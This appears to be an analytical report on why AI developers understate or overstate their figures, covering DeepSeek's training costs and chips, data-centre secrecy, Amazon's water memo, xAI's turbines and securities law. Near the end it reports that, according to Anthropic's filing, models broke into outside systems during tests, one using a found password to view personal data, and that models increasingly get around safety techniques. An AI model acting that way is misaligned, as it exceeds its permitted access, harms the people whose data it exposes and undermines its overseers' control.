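Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million GPU hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The $5.6 million cost estimate assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost far more than $5.6 million to buy.

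DeepSeek wrote that its reported training cost for V3 covered only the "official training" and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out staff costs and the cost of training the early R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. Casper and colleagues use V3 as an example of how narrow accounting can hide the cost of a teacher model.

V3's reported cost probably leaves out more spending on research than on the teacher model. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had taken 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. If V3's own teacher needed a similar amount of extra training, including it would raise V3's total by about 5%. By contrast, if V3's final training run made up 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute spending, as at the companies Denain and Wu examined, that spending totaled between $25 million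 and $58 million, including the final run.

The $5.6 million is believable as the cost of the final run. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Each chip had to average about 35% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers to do this in 2.664 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a separate formula to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. Anyone can confirm the model's size from its published weights, but both checks depend on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of tokens.

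Many people nevertheless took $5.6 million to be the whole cost of building a leading model. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, Nvidia and Broadcom lost a combined $800 billion in market value in a day, according to NBC New York, which also reported DeepSeek's caveat. The report lists the exclusions directly after the total, so specialists had fair warning. But its abstract states that V3 needed "only" 2.788 million GPU-hours for its "full training" and omits the exclusions, so someone who read only the abstract could easily have been misled.

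### Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total hardware a few days after the sell-off. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

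These figures are consistent with DeepSeek's, because they cover all the hardware the company could use, while $5.6 million is the price of renting a small part of it for two months. Running at full capacity, 50,000 chips would provide 2.788 million GPU-hours in 56 hours. The servers in the estimate cost an average of $32,000 per chip, so the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed would have cost about $66 million, almost 12 times the published training cost.

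SemiAnalysis's estimate has several weaknesses. The firm sells its detailed model of chip supply, so outsiders cannot check most of its method. DeepSeek also shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives the same figure of 50,000, but that figure comes from Patel, so it is not a second estimate.

A fleet of 50,000 chips is not evidence of smuggling. Patel and colleagues thought it included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the others were presumably H20s, a weaker version that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. They attributed the fleet's size mainly to the delay before the controls took effect. High-Flyer had been open about some of its early purchases. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) describes the company's 1-billion-yuan computer, which had about 10,000 A100s bought before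 the controls.

Patel and colleagues also argued that the first R1 paper omitted compute because the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than it suggested. The later *Nature* article weakens this argument because it reported 512 H800s for R1, a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already disclosed for V3. But the article appeared eight months after the accusation, and outsiders cannot check the number of chips. The total compute it reported is also much lower than Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which was a fifth of the compute used for pre-training. Either that estimate was too high or DeepSeek left something out.

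### Allegations about restricted chips

In June 2025, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s and tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. According to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a senior official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells. Intelligibberish notes that neither the government nor Reuters explained how DeepSeek had obtained the chips or how US intelligence knew.

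Unemployment Labs later found technical evidence for the second claim. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. Traces of these numbers remain in the finished weights, so the researchers searched for the chip layout that best reproduced them. DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, both released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips. So did four models from three other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

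These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences, but they show only which chips created the starting weights. Unemployment Labs infers that the same chips were used for training, which is likely but unproven. The method cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. It also cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it supports DeepSeek's account of V3 but does not rule out restricted chips.

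| Claim about DeepSeek | Who made it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek | Consistent with the model's size, data and weights |
| It had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips | Patel and colleagues | An estimate with a mostly private method |
| It obtained large volumes of H100s | Unnamed US official, 2025 | None |
| It trained V4 on Blackwells | Unnamed US official, 2026 | The weights match Blackwells |
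| It got chips through smuggling or shell companies | US officials | None |

Huawei's role in V4 is also uncertain. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but did not say which stage. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, concludes that this many chips could handle most of DeepSeek's customer traffic and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that they were used to pre-train V4.

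V4-Pro's developer might have had enough computing power to pre-train it on Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's best Blackwells does as much training as eight to ten Huawei Ascends, so 16,000 Ascends would equal 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The case against Huawei pre-training therefore depends mainly on the fingerprint in the weights.

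### Boasting or hiding

A company that wants to look efficient and one that wants to hide chips would both leave out most of their spending. They would differ more in how willing they are to publish details that outsiders can check.

| Item | To look efficient | To hide restricted chips | DeepSeek's V3 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours of the final run | Publish if low | Publish only if lawful chips could have provided them | Published for each stage |
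| Type and number of chips | Publish if the number is small | Name lawful chips or none | 2,048 H800s |
| Model size and data | Publish | Withhold data if the total would raise suspicion | Published |
| Research and experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Left out, with a note |
| Total chips owned | Leave out | Leave out | Left out |

Either motive would explain the omissions in the last two rows, which account for most of the gap between $5.6 million and SemiAnalysis's estimate. Ordinary practice would explain them too, since engineers usually describe the run that produced a model rather than the company's whole budget. The details DeepSeek published fit a boast slightly better, because they let outsiders check the calculation. A company with a secret stock of unlawful chips could have published the same details, as long as the final run was small enough for its lawful ones.

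Investors were probably not the main audience for V3's low cost. DeepSeek was funded by High-Flyer and had no plans to raise more money, according to ChinaTalk, so it had more to gain from attracting users and engineers. By July 2026 it was raising money, and Liang told investors that the biggest gap with the United States was in computing resources, as Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. This may be true, but saying it also helped justify the fundraising and would reassure anyone worried about smuggled chips. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek paused its next funding round after the remarks leaked.

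### What later Chinese models disclose

V4 is a better test of the two motives because DeepSeek appears to have switched to restricted chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still emphasises efficiency in its introduction, where it reports that V4-Pro needs only 27% as much compute per token as an earlier DeepSeek model when processing very long texts. But unlike the V3 report, it has no table of GPU-hours or costs in its introduction and no section on compute clusters.

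DeepSeek was more open about V4-Pro's compute than about the chips that provided it. It published the model's size and the amount of training data, so anyone can calculate the pre-training compute. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, V4-Pro required about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. At V3's cost per operation, this would be about $16 million, still low enough to advertise. DeepSeek did not publish the cost, though a company that only wanted to look efficient probably would have. The omission is consistent with a wish to hide Nvidia chips from the US government, the Chinese government or both, but DeepSeek may also have wanted to keep its methods from rivals.

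The same total is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which could also suggest that DeepSeek wanted to avoid European rules. Nothing published shows that the threshold influenced the design. The formula is also too rough to establish whether the model is below the threshold, and it would be above if post-training added 5%.

Other Chinese companies have also become less open about their chips. Unemployment Labs lists a disclosed chip type for three of the five earlier models that started on Hoppers, but for none of the six that started on Blackwells. Companies could be concealing their use of Blackwells, or they may have stopped disclosing hardware whichever chips they used. The second explanation fits the two Hopper models without a disclosed chip type, which came out in April and August 2026, around the same time as the Blackwell models. Developers elsewhere often don't disclose their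 hardware either. Ríos and colleagues found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The costs that companies publish may cover only a cheap stage of training. MiniMax reported $0.53 million for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, according to a comparison in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). M1 had also gone through further pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens, which would have cost about $3.4 million at V3's cost per operation. MiniMax's figure is fair because the company specified that it covered reinforcement learning.

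By contrast, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. Cunningham estimates that the model took only about three times as much compute as V3. A company trying to look efficient would have had little reason to publicise the number of chips, but it was good publicity for China's chip industry. Meituan did not name the chip, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, gives credit for hardware only when a developer reports both the type and the amount.

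Independent estimates of individual training runs agree fairly well. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, Unemployment Labs' best estimate is about 180,000 Blackwell-days, while Cunningham's is about 250,000. Part of this agreement comes from their shared method, which multiplies the model's active parameters by its training tokens. Cunningham had to guess the number of tokens.

Estimates of total hardware are much less certain. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around 750,000 chips. The figure covers the whole country, so it cannot show how many DeepSeek has.

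## Fear of public and political reaction

A developer may also play down its models because it fears how the public and politicians will react, even where no law, contract or export control sets a threshold. People who see what AI can do may start to fear for their jobs, their safety or their say in how society is run. Politicians could then regulate the companies, investigate them or take control of the technology, and a company may hope to avoid this by making its models seem less capable. Watts and Zimmerman expected large firms to report lower profits for much the same reason.

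### What voters dislike about AI

Fortune (April 2026) cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one. The article attributed part of the backlash to executives' predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, expected AI to automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. The poll figures cannot confirm that such predictions contributed to the backlash, because people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with its abilities.

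Candidates of both parties in the US midterm elections of November 2026 campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale. Only the fear for jobs clearly depends on what models can do. A data centre can push up bills even if its models are mediocre, and a weak chatbot can still harm a child. A developer that played down its models' abilities would therefore calm only some of its critics. To calm the others, it would have to play down its electricity use or change its products.

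### From hostility to regulation

California offers the clearest evidence that hostility leads to regulation. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on disclosing data centres' water use because he was concerned that regulation could stifle AI. *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that he signed seven data-centre laws in September 2026. Three of them require operators to disclose their use of water and other resources, and three more shift the cost of electrical infrastructure from households to data centres. Lawmakers and environmental campaigners said public backlash had overcome heavy lobbying by technology companies. Both groups have an interest in saying so, but little else explains why Newsom changed course so quickly.

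National politics has moved more slowly. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Transformer also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said of the public's fears, "I think this is becoming a panic," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

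Investigators can act without a new law. At the end of September 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency confirmed in October that it had sent both companies subpoenas. Axios reported that month that the FTC had since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

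Developers could draw opposite lessons from the FTC's subpoenas of OpenAI and Anthropic. One is that it is safer to keep quiet about an incident, because admitting to it invites a subpoena. The other is that overstating safety is risky, because the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices and has a stronger case against a company that has told customers its product is safer than its own records suggest. OpenAI has promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*), which doesn't indicate which lesson it has drawn.

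### Who benefits when one company looks modest

Even if fear does lead to regulation, a single developer may gain little from understating its capabilities, because its rivals share the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new law would cost each of five leading developers $500 million, and that one of them could make the law 1 percentage point less likely by understating its capabilities. It would save itself an expected $5 million and its four rivals a total of $20 million. If it lost $15 million in sales by appearing less capable, it would not do this alone, even though the five companies together would come out $10 million ahead.

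Developers can also oppose regulation without making their AI look weak. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that regards most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

A developer has more reason to understate its figures when a public or political reaction would harm it alone, for example when a county could refuse a permit for its data centre. The developer then gets all the benefit of a low figure, and it loses no sales, since customers rarely care how many generators a site has. If developers respond to these incentives, they should be more guarded about local energy and water figures than about what their models can do.

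### OpenAI's research on jobs

In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing unfavourable findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly left over this. According to Gizmodo's summary, one was Tom Cunningham, who wrote in an internal message on leaving that the team was in effect working as the company's advocacy arm. Cunningham now works at METR, and his staff page there confirms that he was previously on OpenAI's economics team.

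The team's place in the company makes the complaint more plausible. Its leader, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying. Under Chatterji, the team had recently reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. DigiconAsia, citing WIRED's anonymous sources, also says that OpenAI had scaled back studies like its 2023 paper on which parts of the economy were most vulnerable to AI.

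Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, responded in an internal memo that the company should develop solutions as well as identify problems, given its leading role in deploying AI. That would better explain a change in what the economists study than a decision to withhold finished work. Nobody has published a study that OpenAI suppressed. The reports are decent evidence of pressure on researchers, because a named insider complained in writing at the time, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI knew of large job losses and hid them.

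Gizmodo connects the case to Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who left in October 2024 and complained that the constraints on publishing had "become too much". This is weaker support because Brundage gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* and found it hard to say which mattered most, and because his complaint was about publishing in general rather than about jobs.

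OpenAI has continued to publish research on employment. Kollmeyer's *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* describes a 2026 study in which the company's economists put "just 18%" of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term. Even within that group, they thought employers were more likely to reorganise or expand the work than to cut it. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so 18% is about 29 million, and OpenAI did not hide the scale of the possible disruption. The study's reassuring conclusion could be correct, but a company worried about its image would also be happy to release it. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI chose to publish the study because it was reassuring without knowing which other studies the team ran.

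In June 2026, OpenAI launched a programme for outside economists to study the effects of AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI selects the participants, so the programme will address the complaint only if the economists can publish whatever they find.

Leaked documents suggest that Amazon also worries about how it talks about jobs. TechSpot reports that Amazon expected automation to save it $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. Executives reportedly considered replacing the words "AI" and "automation" with "advanced technology", and using "cobot" for a robot that works alongside people. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and denied telling executives to avoid certain terms.

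AI companies have more reason to withhold measurements of present job losses than predictions of future ones. Amodei and Suleyman publicly predict large losses, but investors can also take a forecast that AI will soon do most office work as a sign of how much the product could be worth. Fortune points out that such statements may help justify high valuations. A study showing that customers have already dismissed staff would do less to attract investors, and it would give unions and legislators something to cite.

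### Secrecy around data centres

A data centre's electricity supply gives a rough idea of how much computing it can do. Delta Forge 1, a $3.6 billion campus under construction in Boyce, Louisiana, will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase, enough for 150,000 chips at about 2 kilowatts each. Outsiders still could not tell how many would train models and how many would serve customers.

Residents of Boyce learned little about the project before officials approved it in April 2026. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the developer, Applied Digital, had local officials and at least five state senators sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), and that the agreements used code names such as "Project Lightning". At a town hall in June, officials and the company said an environmental study had found negligible impact, but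 acknowledged that they would not release the study.

Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) are common in data centre deals. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* cites a survey in Virginia that found them in 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre. In Pennsylvania, Spotlight PA (2026) found at least eight signed by state, county and township officials. An NDA can have a similar effect to a false figure on residents who have never heard of a project and assume that none is planned.

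Fear of protest is only one possible motive for secrecy. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) explains that secrecy helps developers get better deals on land and subsidies, and lets them play one location off against another. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that the main reason was securities law, because an official who knew about an unannounced project might unwittingly break insider trading rules. This is a valid concern for a listed company, but it can't justify keeping the environmental study secret once the project was public. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, agreed to a $10 billion data centre without NDAs and posted the water and power agreements on its website.

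Public anger has also made secrecy riskier. Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after early secrecy helped turn residents against it, according to Virginia Business. In March 2026, the company stopped using NDAs with local governments, Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported. Microsoft's *Putting communities first* states that the company will still try to protect trade secrets, such as detailed building designs. Pennsylvania's governor banned such NDAs at state agencies in August, and New Jersey's Senate passed a bill against them in October, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). A company that expects protest may now do better by publishing its figures early.

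### Amazon's water figures

The best direct evidence that a technology company chose a low figure to protect its reputation is about Amazon's water use. SourceMaterial's *Amazon strategised about keeping water use secret* (2025) describes a leaked 2022 memo, written when Amazon's cloud division was about to promise that by 2030 it would return more water than it used. The memo projected that Amazon's data centres would use 7.7 billion gallons a year by 2030. This figure covered water used at the sites, mostly for cooling, but left out the "secondary" water used to generate their electricity.

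Amazon's officials chose the narrower count because of "reputational risk". They wrote that neither customers nor the media were paying attention to secondary use, and that including it would double the campaign's size and budget. They also called publishing the volumes "a one-way door" and wrote that it should happen only if regulators required it or the lack of data undermined the campaign.

Counting only direct use makes Amazon's planned savings look larger. The company aimed to cut its direct use by 36%, from 7.7 to 4.9 billion gallons. If secondary use was about as large as direct use, as the doubling suggests, the same saving would be only 18% of the total.

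Amazon called the memo obsolete and said it misrepresented the company's current approach. It also pointed out that other companies leave out secondary use. That makes the narrow count easier to defend, but it doesn't change the reason the officials gave for it. A developer that left the compute used to generate synthetic data out of its training total would be making a similar choice. No comparable memo about training compute has become public.

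### xAI's turbines in Memphis

A dispute over gas turbines shows how hard it can be to count even physical equipment. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines that it had not sought a permit for. It later asked for permission to operate 15. *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis* (Sainz, 2025) reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights organisation NAACP, hired a firm to fly over the site and found up to 35 turbines running at times.

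After speaking to xAI, Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that the site had 35 turbines but that the company was using only 15, according to the local television station WREG. But thermal images that the law centre released in April 2025 showed more than 30 in operation, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Both accounts could be true if they describe different days, but the images are better evidence than a second-hand assurance from the company.

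The application for 15 turbines may not have been an understatement. Officials said an exemption allowed xAI to run turbines for up to 364 days without a permit, so the company may have applied only for those it meant to keep. The Southern Environmental Law Center denied that any such exemption existed. The center (2025) reported that a satellite image showed at least 24 turbines still at the site when the county published the permit in July 2025, but such an image cannot show whether they were running.

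In May 2026 the NAACP, an opponent of xAI, thought the company's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, had 33 temporary turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. Because the regulator had the higher number, the gap is not evidence that xAI hid turbines from it. By June the plant had at least 57, and the plaintiffs alleged that xAI was misleading the permitting authorities about its plans (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says*).

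The regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown ruled in October 2026 that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the NAACP's lawsuit proceed. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, more than three times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

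Floodlight notes that xAI promoted the Memphis site as the world's largest AI supercomputer, and the evidence here does not suggest that the company wanted to hide its computing power. If xAI did understate anything, it was the number of turbines, in what it told local officials.

### Developers who warn about their own technology

Several developers keep telling the public how dangerous AI could become, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that they try to look harmless. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower AI development and argued that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" could make the risks worse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably.

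In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside tests for leading developers, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

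Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Two months earlier, he had told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were worried. Sacks would rather make companies liable for harm than have a government agency approve their models, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

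Critics who want more regulation have similar suspicions. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks that Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but also that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

The proposed waiting period could help or hurt the leader. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of an American rival and both must wait 90 days after reaching a certain level. Anthropic can continue on day 90 and the rival on day 180, so Anthropic keeps its lead and faces less pressure to rush. But a foreign developer outside the law could use those 90 days to catch up. Testing costs also favour large companies. A $20 million testing programme would cost 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 40% at one that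 earns $50 million. The law can avoid this by exempting smaller companies, as California's does for its main duties.

Sacks's explanation does not easily account for the power to block training, since the government would be most likely to use that power against whichever company had the strongest model. A developer that only wanted to keep out competitors could have asked for less intrusive rules. The employee letter also fits better with the warnings being sincere, because an ordinary engineer gains little from complicated regulation, although many employees probably own shares in their companies. Amodei could also believe the warnings and still prefer rules that suit Anthropic.

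Whatever their main motive, these developers evidently do not think that talking about danger will ruin them. Warnings can also serve as advertising, as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra may have done.

### Which subjects show restraint

| Subject | What developers or their staff say openly | Evidence of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Forecasts of very large losses | Moderate for OpenAI's research on job effects |
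| Energy and water | Claims about the size of their computing clusters | Strong for Amazon's water use, disputed for xAI's turbines, and mixed with commercial motives for NDAs |
| Extinction and other catastrophes | Warnings and calls for a slower pace | Little |

Developers are most guarded with residents and local officials, who can delay a particular building, and most open with investors and national politicians. This roughly fits their incentives, because a company can lose a permit by disclosing its turbine count, while a warning about AI in general applies to the whole industry.

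People at an AI developer can also warn about AI in general while reassuring the public about their own products. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Both judgements may be right, since future models will be more capable. But only the second is about products Anthropic already sells, and a regulator would need test results and incident reports for those models to check it.

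## The rewards for overclaiming, and which pressure prevails where

A developer that looks strong can charge more for its shares and services and can hire better researchers. These rewards are often much larger than the burdens it avoids by looking weak. The rewards and burdens also come from different people, so a company may exaggerate a model's capabilities to one audience and understate them to another.

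### Who rewards a high claim

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 shows how much money can depend on investors' opinions of a developer. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. If flattering claims had raised the offer price by just 1%, the sellers would have received about $800 million more, or about 800 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

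Other developers compete for the same money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), up to three American companies might list at more than $1 trillion within the year, and Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

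Investors discount what developers tell them. The research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic credit for scoring 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, when OpenAI's best model scored 58.6%. But it estimated that such leads halve in 6 to 12 months, which would reduce this one from 10.6 points to about 5. It put more weight on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because customers had built it into their systems and would find it hard to replace. Because leads on tests fade quickly, an inflated score is worth most to a company about to sell shares or sign a large contract.

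Customers can try a model before committing to it, which limits exaggeration. But few have time to try every model, so they choose which ones to look at partly by published scores. Researchers choosing an employer also care who is ahead. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported in July that some people at Google DeepMind were burnt out from feeling one step behind competitors, while others blamed the company's military contract.

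Governments buy AI too, but a strong model does not guarantee a sale. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic had refused to allow some lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about the terms of use rather than the models' abilities, so it is weak evidence of whether officials reward exaggeration.

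### How securities law treats high and low claims

The main American rule against misleading investors is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In connection with buying or selling shares, it prohibits false statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make a company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

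Silence alone does not break this rule, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A listed developer is therefore fairly safe if it never mentions its training costs, but it is taking a risk if it advertises a cheap final run without mentioning that research cost ten times as much.

In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over a false claim and an omission about its AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto told investors that the system eliminated human order taking, but the SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto had also failed to disclose that the speech recognition in its early systems belonged to another company. It settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no fine.

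Large companies have more to fear from their own shareholders. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material error in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim roughly what they lost, up to the offer price, unless the company shows that something else caused the loss. If an error had made Anthropic's shares fall $20 below the offer price, the maximum claim would have been

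980 million × $20 = $19.6 billion.

American law also gives listed companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but not in initial public offerings. Vague praise is much safer than a number because courts usually assume that no reasonable investor relies on a phrase like "world-class AI", whereas a plaintiff can check whether a benchmark score is false.

A company can also be sued for understating. In the late 1970s Basic Incorporated, an American industrial company, repeatedly denied that it was negotiating a merger when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued because they had missed the higher price. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company.

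By the same reasoning, a secret AI model could be material. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion privately sees a 5% chance that a new model will raise its value by half. The expected gain is about $44 billion. The developer could probably stay silent about the model, but it would take a legal risk by telling shareholders it had nothing special in development.

A stock market listing also makes it riskier to understate compute to a regulator. If the European Commission fined a listed developer for a false report and the share price fell, shareholders could sue over any earlier assurance that the company was obeying the law. The expected penalty would then be much larger than the fine.

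### What Anthropic told investors about capability and risk

An American prospectus must describe the company's business and the material risks of buying its shares, but no rule specifically requires it to include benchmark scores or training compute. The SEC also does not vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Length is weak evidence of candour, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves. An investor who has read a warning will find it harder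 to claim later that the company hid the danger.

But some of the disclosures are specific. Anthropic wrote that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also said they have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Mills reports that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and viewed someone's personal information.

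Anthropic may have had little choice about disclosing these break-ins. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, that a company can mislead investors by calling a risk hypothetical when it has already happened. A prospectus that warned only that models *might* break into outside systems would have invited the same complaint. This legal risk discourages developers from understating dangerous capabilities, at least once an incident has occurred.

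*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that the filing still plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems with controlling AI as ordinary business issues. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as making AI that builds better AI the core of the business plan, with Anthropic warning that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. On that reading, Anthropic plays up how profitable this ability will be while playing down how dangerous it is.

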